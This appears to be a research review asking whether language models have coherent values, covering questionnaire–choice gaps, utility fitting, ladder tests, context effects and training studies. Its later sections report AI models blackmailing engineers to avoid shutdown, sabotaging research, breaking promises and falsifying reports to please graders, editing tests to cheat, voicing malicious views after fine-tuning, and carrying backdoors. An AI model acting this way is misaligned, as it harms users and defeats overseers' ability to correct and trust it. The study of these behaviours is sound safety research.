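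More capable models may have a smaller gap. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers only in the abstract comparisons, stated and revealed rankings tended to correlate more strongly in more capable models. In STONIC, ratings predicted choices best in the two Qwen3.6 models, which were among the newest in the study. Results from small, old models may therefore exaggerate the problem, but it also occurs in capable ones. Hung's main analysis included GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the models' rankings still depended heavily on the instrument used.

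Models also differ in which stated attitudes go with which decisions. In *Value–Action Alignment in Large Language Models under Privacy–Prosocial Conflict*, Chen, Yu and Hu (2026) gave models, within one session, questionnaires about privacy, helping others and sharing personal data. Concern for privacy discourages people from sharing data, while willingness to help others encourages it. The models varied substantially in how closely they followed this pattern.

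### Whether reasoning closes the gap

An assistant rarely picks from a list of actions, so written advice is a more realistic test. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, models marked the values they would encourage or discourage and then wrote advice, either directly or after four steps of explicit reasoning. Another language model labelled the values in the advice. The table shows F1 scores for how well these labels matched the stated values in 500 scenarios.

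| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Reasoning widened the gap between stated values and advice in three of the four models, and the gap remained large in all four. GPT-4o's reasoning often mentioned stimulation, power and achievement, but its advice left them out. The researchers call this "pseudo-deliberation", meaning reasoning that looks principled but does not bring the advice into line with the stated values.

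Part of the gap may arise because good advice can leave some values out. A model that has to judge all ten values might mark achievement as worth encouraging, but leave it out of a short reply to a daughter who is worn out by her mother's calls. The scoring treats the missing value as neutral and counts a mismatch. Errors by the scorer, whose agreement with human annotators was about 0.62, would also lower the F1 scores. Advice that opposes a value the model had marked as worth encouraging would be more worrying than advice that doesn't mention it.

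Having other language-model agents check and rewrite the finished advice narrowed the gap more reliably than having them correct the reasoning. This approach may help a company that wants its chatbot to express certain values. But if other agents have to add a value to the text, its presence isn't evidence that the original model held it.

### What human inconsistency excuses

People are inconsistent too. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere toured the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of widespread prejudice against Asians. Only one of the 251 hotels, restaurants and other establishments they visited turned them away. Six months later, he wrote to ask the establishments whether they would accept Chinese guests. Of the 128 that answered, 92% said they would not.

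People often cite this study as proof that attitudes don't guide behaviour, but *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that this is a misreading. LaPiere saw an attitude as a tendency to act, and his letters showed that a questionnaire can fail to measure that tendency. *Not all attitudes are created equal* (Sechrest, 2010) quotes LaPiere's complaint that social attitudes are seldom more than "a verbal response to a symbolic situation". Nearly every response in the studies of models is also a verbal response to a symbolic situation, including the choices that researchers call actions.

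LaPiere's comparison is also flawed because a clerk may have welcomed the couple while a manager answered the letter. Tests of models can have the same flaw, since a model may adopt one persona when it fills in a questionnaire and another when it talks to a distressed user.

In 1968, the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed decades of research on whether people who show more of a trait than others in one situation, such as conscientiousness, also show more of it in another. The correlations were usually low, though above zero. Mischel and others later looked for consistency in how a person's behaviour changes with the situation. For example, a child might regularly become aggressive when adults scold but not when other children tease.

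How well people's values predict their behaviour depends on the value. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found strong relations for stimulation and tradition and moderate ones for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction. The relations were only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms partly hide the influence of values. If everyone feels pressure to help their family, helping reveals little about how much a person values benevolence. Post-training could have a similar effect by making nearly all models sound kind, however else they differ.

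Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022) found in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?* that values also predict behaviour better in people who consider them important. This resembles the result that models' firmer stated preferences predict their choices better. It also suggests that averaging over all values can make the link between values and behaviour look weaker than it is for the values that matter most.

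Many people's words correlate only weakly with their choices, but they still have values. So a weak correlation can't prove that a model has no values, and it's unreasonable to demand that a model's ratings, choices and advice always agree.

But the reply doesn't show that models are as consistent as people. Bardi and Schwartz tested whether people who value tradition more than others also behave more traditionally. *Knowing But Not Doing* tested whether the values that rank high on a questionnaire also rank high in choices, so a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4 means something different in each study.

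People's lapses also tend to have explanations that don't apply to a chatbot. A son who values time with his mother may skip a visit because he is exhausted or can't afford the train. A model writing advice isn't tired and gives up nothing by following the values it has just stated, so its mismatches need another explanation, such as a format effect or a rule from training.

We believe the son values his mother's company, despite his lapses, because he has made sacrifices for it over many years and feels guilty when he stays away. If a model resembles him only in his lapses, we have no such reason to think it has values. Evidence from people's behaviour can justify holding a model to a lower standard of consistency, but the model still has to meet that standard.

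The reply doesn't help someone who needs to predict what a model will do. A correlation of 0.32 means that one set of scores accounts for about 10% of the variation in the other. A counselling company that chose a model by questionnaire would learn little about the advice its clients would get, even if questionnaires predicted human counsellors' advice no better. It would learn more by looking for the kind of pattern Mischel sought, testing whether the model reliably supports clients' independence from employers but not from parents, and whether that pattern holds for new clients.

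## Whether choices stay coherent across options, framings and tasks

A model's choices can fit a consistent pattern even if its questionnaire answers don't predict them. Suppose a model would rather protect a daughter's privacy than spare her mother's feelings, and would rather spare those feelings than save the daughter an hour. If its choices are coherent, it will also protect her privacy rather than save her the hour. Some researchers think that when thousands of choices fit together like this, the reason is a system of values.

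### How choices become utilities

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

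The aim was to give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher number. Models don't always give the same answer, so the researchers used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The outcome with the higher draw wins:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

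Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Suppose receiving a horse has a mean utility of 1.0 and receiving a kayak has a mean utility of 0.5, each with a variance of 0.5. Dividing the difference between the means (0.5) by the square root of the summed variances (1) gives 0.5, so the model should choose the horse with probability Φ(0.5), or 0.69.

If we add a gift of ten dollars, with a mean of 0 and the same variance, the model should choose the kayak over the money 69% of the time and the horse over the money Φ(1.0), or 84%, of the time. Two of the comparisons among these three options thus predict the third. If the model usually took the money over the horse, its choices would form a cycle, and no set of utilities could fit them well.

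### Coherence and scale

Choices fitted this scheme better in more capable models, as measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. If a model chose at random between the outcomes in every pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, but in the largest models less than 1% did. The fitted utilities also predicted choices that had not been used in the fitting, and these predictions were more accurate for larger models.

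Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities held beyond simple pairwise choices. A coin toss for $100 should have a utility halfway between that of $100 and that of nothing, and larger models came closer to this rule. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire in a Boston museum. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, which is a high rate if the list of options was long.

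The most widely discussed results are exchange rates. To work these out, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each good, such as lives saved in one country:

utility of N lives = a × ln(N) + b

They then calculated how many lives in one country have the same utility for a model as one life in another. By this method, one Japanese life had the same utility for GPT-4o as roughly ten American lives, and GPT-4o's own wellbeing had more utility than that of a middle-class American.

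Because the curve is logarithmic, a modest preference can produce a large exchange rate. If a is 0.25 for both countries and b is 0.58 higher for Japan, the rate is about ten American lives to one Japanese life. But if both variances are 0.5, the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life only about 72% of the time. Khan and colleagues also found that when they offered GPT-4o a neutral option in comparisons of lives, it always took that option.

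Mazeika and colleagues checked whether superficial changes affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typos, changed the wording and the option labels, and placed the questions after long software-engineering logs. The utilities remained strongly correlated across these changes. When a model picked the same letter after the two options were swapped, the researchers counted it as indifferent between them, which made the utilities better at predicting its other choices.

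They conclude that language models have "coherent value systems", and that these suggest "genuine internal utilities". Some of their evidence comes from the models' internal activity, but most of it comes from the models' choices.

### Orderly choices without values

Someone who always picks the word that comes first in the alphabet will never choose one word over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. A utility function would fit their choices perfectly, even if they didn't care about the alphabet. A good fit therefore shows that choices follow an order, but showing that the order comes from a value takes further evidence.

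Models' choices can follow simple orderings, such as numerical size or the alphabet. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of numbers, baby names and invented cities. The models picked the larger number 70% to 79% of the time. They also favoured names that were common among babies born in 2020, and most favoured names that start with a vowel. These preferences were reproducible, but their strength and sometimes their direction depended on which of 50 similar questions the researchers asked. When asked which name or city it would put first, Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly chose the one that came first alphabetically.

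Blumer and colleagues' results show that a model can have a stable preference that nobody would call a value, much as people have favourite numbers. But they chose questions with no right answer and little at stake, so the results don't show that choices about human lives are equally arbitrary.

Almost everyone would rank many of the 500 outcomes the same way. A model that has learned what people consider good and bad will put a fall in global poverty above an asteroid strike, whether or not it cares about either. It will also rank more consistently as it learns more about the world. We would therefore expect coherence to rise with scores on a knowledge test if models were developing a value system, but also if they were only learning more about how people rank things.

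### Ladders of seven steps

A harder test is to change an option slightly and see whether the choices change in the right direction. As Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar argue in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), a model that prefers A to B should normally still prefer A after A is improved. If it switches to B, its preferences are circular, because it prefers A to B, the improved A to the original, and B to the improved A.

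Claude Opus 4.6 turned each outcome taken from the collection by Mazeika and colleagues into a "ladder" of seven versions. The original was the fourth step, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. The steps were meant to vary in quality rather than number, for example from a poor generator to an excellent one instead of from one generator to five. People checked the ladders, and another model, GPT-5.5, checked the order of the steps. One hundred ladders passed these checks.

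Each tested model then compared every step with 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, and the ladder's step was listed first in half of the trials. This gave 3,000 curves per model. Each curve shows how often the model chose each of a ladder's seven steps over one statement. A curve is "strictly monotone" if it never falls. The two invented curves below differ only at step 5.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Result |
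|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices won | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Pass |
| Share of choices won | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.90 | Fail |

Across 16 configurations (models with reasoning on or off), the share of curves that passed ranged from 10.1% for a model without post-training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The table shows results for three sizes of GPT-5.4. Its last two columns give the share of curves with a statistically significant trend across the seven steps.

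| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, with reasoning | Trend, no reasoning | Trend, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |

The largest of the three GPT-5.4 models was less coherent than the middle one, with or without reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, passed 60.0% of the time, slightly more than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. This is evidence against the claim that coherence simply grows with scale. Reasoning helped all three GPT-5.4 models more than size did, but GLM-4.5's pass rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7% when Ajayi and colleagues switched its reasoning on.

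### How harsh the ladder test is

In the failing curve above, step 5 won 9 of its 20 comparisons and step 4 won 10, so one changed answer could have prevented the failure. If each answer were an independent random draw, a model whose true chances of choosing each step matched the passing curve would still produce a failing curve more than half the time. But the researchers set the temperature to 0, and the models mostly gave the same answer each time they saw a pair. The real answers were therefore less random than independent draws, and chance probably explains only some of the failures.

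The score also falls quickly as small errors add up. A curve can drop at six points. If the chance of a drop were 8% at each, about 61% of curves would pass, close to the average for the 16 configurations. This helps reconcile the results with the very low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues found. Their sets of three mostly contained quite different outcomes, while neighbouring steps of a ladder are nearly the same, so a small error is enough to put them in the wrong order.

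Three other results suggest that the models' choices are far from random:

- When the researchers had the models compare two steps of a ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time on average.
- A rising curve fitted most of the results closely, even when the actual curve had a dip.
- Knowing the step helped to predict choices that the researchers had held back. The predictions separated wins from losses with a score of 0.92, compared with 0.66 when the researchers shuffled the steps (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

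The test is too lenient in one respect, though, because a flat curve never falls and therefore passes. If a model always answered "A", each option would win half of its comparisons at every step, and the model would score 100%. Flat curves seem to be common for Claude Opus 4.6. With reasoning, 80.1% of its curves passed but only 58.0% had a significant trend, so at least 22% passed without one. Some flat curves may be sensible, since even an excellent generator shouldn't beat a cure for a disease. But a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model responds more strongly to what makes an option good. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the share of curves that passed and lowered the share with a significant trend, so some of the improvement may come from flatter curves.

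Forced choice can also make people look incoherent about things they value. Someone torn between two careers may still be torn after the first offers a slightly higher salary. If they had to choose every day, they might pick the first career on Monday and turn it down on Tuesday, after the salary rose, even though they care a great deal about both. The test would count this as incoherent. Ajayi and colleagues expect a coherent model to pass nearly 100% of the time, but they did not give the test to people, who might fall well short of that.

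The failures were most common for outcomes about religion and personal freedom, and least common for those about life and species. The researchers suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training data. That is plausible, but the comparison uses only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species.

The ladder results show that models' preferences are imprecise when the outcomes are similar, not that models lack preferences. A low rate of cycles among very different outcomes can hide this imprecision.

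### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

The ladders change the options and keep the question the same. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) keeps the options and changes the deployment context, which is the task the model is doing when a value matters. Mazeika and colleagues had only put unrelated text before their questions, which is no reason for a model's answers to change.

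Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, made more than 1.2 million choices in total. They had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. In a neutral version, they saw only the question. In each case they could reason briefly before choosing.

One experiment asked models about pairs of countries, for example which has better "vibes", cooler people or a higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers compared the choices between each pair of tasks, and found significant differences in 37% of the 300 comparisons. In Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task also made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, while two smaller changes, rewording the question and changing the temperature, did so in 10% and 5%.

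All five models also shifted in the same direction, which random answers would not produce. They favoured poorer countries, mostly in the Global South, more in vlog scripts than on average, and richer countries more under the neutral question.

The other experiment used 50 outcomes, including deaths prevented in different regions, gains and losses of money, and changes to the AI itself. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a separate set of Thurstonian utilities for each task. The broad order hardly changed, and the correlation between the rankings from two tasks averaged 0.96. This fits an earlier finding by Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?*, that GPT-4o and several large open models were relatively consistent across uses, translations and questions on the same topic, though less so on topics such as euthanasia.

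Finer rankings were less stable. On average across the models, 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the tasks. Most of these moves were small, and the average move from one task to another was 2.5 places out of 50. Outcomes about animals and human lives moved most, and world events such as nuclear war moved least.

Small shifts between tasks can still change an important comparison. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script, and for none in the other three contexts. A researcher who tested only one of these tasks could report either that the model puts its own preservation above a human life or that it doesn't.

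### What the factor of 2.47 means

Trhlik and colleagues also calculated an "exchange rate" for every pair of outcomes by dividing one outcome's utility by the other's. For the median pair, the highest rate among the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. A rate of 10 to 1 in one context could therefore be about 25 to 1 or 4 to 1 in another.

The factor compares the two most extreme contexts out of five. Between two typical contexts, it was about 1.55. Some of the difference would appear even if the true utilities never changed, because choosing the highest and lowest of five estimates favors those with large errors. A tiny change in a utility near zero can also greatly alter any ratio that involves it, which may be why the rate changed by a factor of 22 or more for the least stable tenth of pairs.

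The factor does not apply directly to GPT-4o's rate of ten American lives for one Japanese life, because the two studies define exchange rates differently. Trhlik and colleagues divide utilities, while Mazeika and colleagues find the numbers of lives with equal utility. On the logarithmic curve that Mazeika and colleagues use, a small change in utility can produce a large change in the rate. In the example with a slope of 0.25, a further utility difference of only 0.23 would raise the rate from 10 to 1 to about 25 to 1. Anyone quoting such a rate as a fact about a model should therefore first check that it holds across several tasks.

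### Arguing both sides

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests whether a model keeps the same position on an issue when two prompts assume opposite sides of it. It uses 115,000 pairs of prompts based on controversies described in Wikipedia. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes that sweatshops harm workers overall, and the second asks why it believes that they are a necessary and even beneficial part of economic development.

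A model is consistent if it condemns sweatshops in reply to both prompts, defends them in both replies, or stays neutral in both, and inconsistent if it argues for whatever each prompt assumes. Another language model judges each pair of replies. Consistency ranged from about 10% to 80% across models, and Gupta and colleagues found high consistency only in Claude models.

In an earlier version of the results, with scores from 0 to 100, GPT-4o scored 24.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68.3. Refusing both prompts earned full marks, and refusing one earned half. This rule affects Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused at least one prompt in 46% of pairs, more than Claude Sonnet 4, which did so in 11%. However, Claude Sonnet 4 often replied that it lacked enough information to answer, including to both prompts in 15% of pairs.

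The judge seems to understate high scores. People gave an average of 99 to a sample of the replies written to be consistent, while the judge gave the full set an average of 81.5. For replies written to be inconsistent, people gave 3 and the judge gave 8.1. These errors are far too small to explain the difference between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

The benchmark is better evidence about how models treat their users than about what they value. Gupta and colleagues worry that a user who asks only one of the two questions may come away with a view that depends on how they phrased it. But a model that writes both essays may have understood "explain why you believe" as a request for a persuasive essay. A debating coach can write both and still hold a firm opinion on sweatshops. A model with no opinion at all could also score 100 by always staying neutral. A high score therefore shows that a model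 resists the assumption in a question, but we can only tell whether it does so because of a value it holds by examining its replies.

### Context-sensitive values

People also say different things in different settings, and we don't conclude from this that they have no values. A nurse may stress costs and public policy in a newspaper article about home care but, in a letter to her brother, write only about their father's wish to stay in his own house. She may even recommend different things, because the article has to suit thousands of families and the letter only one.

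A model whose choices change between tasks is therefore not necessarily incoherent. The invented figures below show how often two models recommend setting boundaries, depending on how many times a day the mother phones.

| Model and task | 1 call | 3 calls | 6 calls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, private advice | 20% | 60% | 95% | 58% |
| Model 1, newspaper article | 10% | 40% | 80% | 43% |
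| Model 2, private advice | 60% | 35% | 80% | 58% |
| Model 2, newspaper article | 45% | 70% | 15% | 43% |

Both models recommend boundaries less often in the newspaper task, and the average drop is the same. But only Model 1 seems to value the daughter's independence. In both tasks, it recommends boundaries more often as the calls intrude more on her life. It is just more cautious in the newspaper, perhaps because it has no information about each reader's family. Model 2's recommendations don't vary consistently with how intrusive the calls are in either task. Comparing only the averages would not reveal this difference between the models.

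If a model has a context-sensitive value, its choices should therefore follow three patterns. Within each task, they should shift in the same direction when more of the valued thing is at stake. Differences between tasks should depend on something relevant, such as the audience or the purpose of the text, so that researchers can predict the model's choices in a task they haven't tried. Irrelevant changes, such as new option labels, should have little effect. If the model has no such value, its choices will follow irrelevant details, or researchers will need a new rule for every task.

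By this standard, the existing evidence is mixed. The broad rankings that hold in all five contexts, and the shared direction of the shifts between them, look more like sensitivity to context than noise. Some of the other changes are harder to justify. Choices about which country has a higher life expectancy also depended on the task, though less than choices about vibes did, and the answer to a factual question shouldn't change because it is for a vlog. It is also unclear why a human life should matter less, relative to preventing changes to an AI, in a school essay. The reversals on the ladders are even harder to justify, because the task was the same at every step.

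Combining the two designs would give a much better test. Researchers could put the same ladders into several tasks, use some of the tasks to work out how the model's choices depend on the audience and purpose, and then predict its choices in the other tasks. They would also have to decide in advance whether they were testing the default persona or something that should persist when the persona changes.

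Even this would not show whether a model that chooses differently in a Reddit post does so because its preference has changed or because it is guessing what the user wants the post to say. Trhlik and colleagues raise this question themselves. Researchers could ask the model for its own recommendation after it has written the post. If that recommendation is the same after every kind of text, the task probably affected only what the model wrote for the user. If it changes with the text, the preference itself may depend on the task, although the model could also be staying consistent with what it has just written. To help separate these two explanations, researchers could ask in a new conversation and present the finished text as someone else's work.

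## Evidence from training and from inside the model

A model that keeps advising people to set boundaries may value their independence, repeat advice columns, or write what it expects a grader to reward. Researchers can learn more about which explanation is right by changing something in the model and checking what else changes, because collecting more of its advice won't distinguish between them.

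Suppose researchers train a model only on replies that defend employees' privacy against their employers. If the model then refuses to help a father track his adult daughter's phone, the two behaviours probably have a common cause, because nobody trained the model to refuse the father. If only its advice about employers changes, the training probably added a narrow habit. A common cause could be a value, but it could also be a character that the model has taken on or a belief about which answers score well.

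Fine-tuning examples don't by themselves determine which values a model adopts. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing a "model spec", a developer's written account of how its model should behave. They then fine-tuned the models on example conversations. Two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents had discussed different specs.

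### Training that carried over to unlike situations

The best evidence that value training can generalize comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to stop Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas in which an AI acts on its own. In one, the AI handles a company's email and learns that an engineer who is having an affair is about to shut it down. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Two other dilemmas gave the AI a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

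The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over the three tests.

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | about 30 million | 3% |
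| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises users about the users' own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on thousands of examples of the right behaviour, in situations much like the tests, helped only a little. The examples worked far better when the AI also explained in them why it was behaving well. To get these explanations, Kutasov and colleagues generated the examples using a prompt with added instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules, then deleted those instructions before training.

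The advice examples were least like the tests. In these examples, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI only advised the user. It had no tools, and its own survival was not at stake. Yet training on a small set of these conversations nearly eliminated blackmail and sabotage in the tests. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit of misbehaviour, while training on situations similar to the tests did not improve results on separate audits.

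Questionnaires mostly failed to show this kind of link between words and actions. The quality of the advice also mattered a great deal. In the last step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time, so training on conversations about dilemmas wasn't enough by itself.

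In another experiment, training on text that wasn't about Claude's own conversations cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The text consisted of documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail. Many described ordinary difficult conversations, and some showed an AI managing self-criticism or setting healthy boundaries.

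One result suggests that the better behaviour belongs to a character. Before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The weights were the same, so the model's restraint depended partly on whether it identified the role as its own. This fits the view of Marks and colleagues that post-training refines one character among many.

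### Training that stayed narrow

Other results are less encouraging. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey and Kutasov both work at Anthropic, and Lindsey was writing seven months later.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues tried many versions of their training data and present techniques that worked surprisingly well. Their most obvious attempt, training on situations like the tests, is an example of narrow learning. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. A company that looked only at the blackmail test would have concluded that Sonnet 4.5 had acquired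 a value.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AIs made it behave worse on tests that resembled the documents, but that this effect tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason. Whether the documents depicted aligned or misaligned AIs made little difference on more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.

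Kutasov and colleagues found instead that the benefits of their documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers adjust it toward the attempts that score well. However, their tasks rewarded harmless behaviour. This is an easier test of whether a value lasts than training on mathematics or coding, where the scoring doesn't reward keeping it. The two studies also used different models and documents, so it isn't clear which difference matters most.

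### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour can also lead to others. In 2025 experiments later published in *Nature*, Jan Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws the user hadn't asked for. The model then gave malicious answers about 20% of the time to a selection of questions unrelated to code, such as that AIs should enslave humans, while the original model almost never did. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment".

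A habit of writing bad code can't explain these answers or why the effect depended on whether users had asked for the insecure code. A reasonable explanation is that the training made the model more likely to play the kind of character who would secretly harm a user, and who has opinions about many things besides code.

This explanation has limits, because the remaining 80% of answers were not malicious. If the training had simply replaced the assistant's values with malicious ones, most of its answers to these questions should have been malicious. The training seems instead to have changed how often the model answers as a different character. A persona under specified conditions seemed the best candidate for holding a value, but this result complicates that view because the same conditions can produce two personas.

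*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) cites later studies that trace different kinds of misaligned behaviour to a shared part of a model's internal activity. Cho and colleagues suspect, but have not yet tested, that models already represent different kinds of goodness close together, so that reversing one tends to reverse the others. If they are right, broad effects would be weaker evidence of a unified character, since behaviours could shift together just because the network stores them close to each other.

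### Values that please the grader

During reinforcement learning, a program or another model, called the grader, scores the model's work. A model can score well by caring about what the grader is supposed to reward, or by working out what the grader will reward and providing it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency "reward-seeking" in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, their shorter account of the work, gives an example in which a user asks for a random odd number, but the model replies with 4 after a stray block of text shows that a grader rewards even numbers.

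Such examples are suggestive, but telling a model what a grader wants is a poor test. The model may not believe it, or may recognize the test and side with the user because it expects that answer to score well. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed by fine-tuning it on thousands of generated articles, memos and manuals describing a world in which the grader prefers one thing and another party prefers the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI had responded.

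The opposition between the two parties is essential. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others shared it. A model that learns that graders like single quotation marks in code might use them because it assumes users like them too. If the documents state that users prefer double quotation marks, this explanation no longer works. The measure is the difference between the two copies:

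grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader prefers it − rate when the grader prefers the opposite

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They began with choices of coding style that hardly matter, such as the type of quotation mark. Later versions sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, how often the models sided with one over the other changed much less.

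The researchers then tested honesty with a coding task. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often the earliest and latest versions of the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
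| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it was given any documents, the late version broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. Documents in which OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty barely changed that rate, but documents in which the grader rewarded honesty nearly eliminated the promise-breaking. A second test, which pressures the model to falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training models to please a known party and seeing whether the method identified that party. It usually did, although a model trained to please users still leaned towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. The average grader gap for one coding choice rose from 33 percentage points in the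 original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

These results come from a single training run, and the finished o3 had safety training that these versions lacked. One party's documents may have been more convincing, but that can't easily explain why the gap grew during training. The researchers also considered whether later versions just absorbed or recalled the documents better, and found that this did not adequately explain the change.

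Reward-seeking is a serious rival explanation for the approved-sounding values that models express. Graders that score advice presumably favor kindness, fairness and respect for people's choices. A reward-seeking model would therefore give kind answers on a questionnaire, choose the kind option in a dilemma and write kind advice. It could do so consistently across wordings, formats and tasks, so the consistency that earlier studies looked for can't rule out this explanation. Højmark and colleagues similarly argue that a good score on a safety test may not distinguish a model that shares its developers' aims from one that has worked out what the test rewards.

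The two kinds of model would behave differently if they were trained to expect graders to reward something else. Researchers could train one copy of a model on documents in which graders reward advice to obey one's parents, while users and developers prefer advice that protects independence, and train another copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped. If each copy gives the daughter the advice its graders reward, the model probably doesn't value her independence. Following the graders on quotation marks would be much weaker evidence, because a person with firm values may also readily adopt an employer's house style.

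A model that always tries to please its grader has a stable disposition, and an interpretationist might say that it values approval. But it would be a mistake to infer its values from what it writes. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, so finding that a model doesn't pursue reward in a narrow sense would not establish that it means what it writes.

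This explanation could also apply to Kutasov and colleagues' results. Fine-tuning on written advice involves no grader, but the model they started from had already been through reinforcement learning. The advice may have given it better values, or a better idea of what its graders would approve of in an unfamiliar dilemma. The model improved broadly, so it probably had not just memorised the right answer to one test, but both explanations predict this.

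### Models describing what training did to them

When researchers have trained a tendency into a model, they can check the model's description of that tendency against what they trained. *Tell me about yourself*, a 2025 paper by Betley and others, describes models trained on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles. The examples never named the behaviour. When asked, the models trained on risky gambles described themselves as bold or willing to take risks. A model trained to write insecure code reported that its code was insecure.

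So a model's self-description can contain information about its dispositions that it did not copy from a description in its training examples. In the same experiments, some models had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. These models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, but by default they could not name the trigger. A model might therefore correctly report that it favours independence but be unable to report that it stops doing so when a parent is paying for the conversation.

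The trained tendencies were also strong, simple and recent. A model's supposed values come from many stages of training with conflicting effects, and may be much harder for it to report. Kutasov and colleagues asked models trained on the constitution open questions in two forms, one about what Claude thinks and the other about what "you" think. The answers differed, even for Claude Opus 4.5 and even when the training included high-quality conversations about the assistant's values. The researchers take this to mean that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character.

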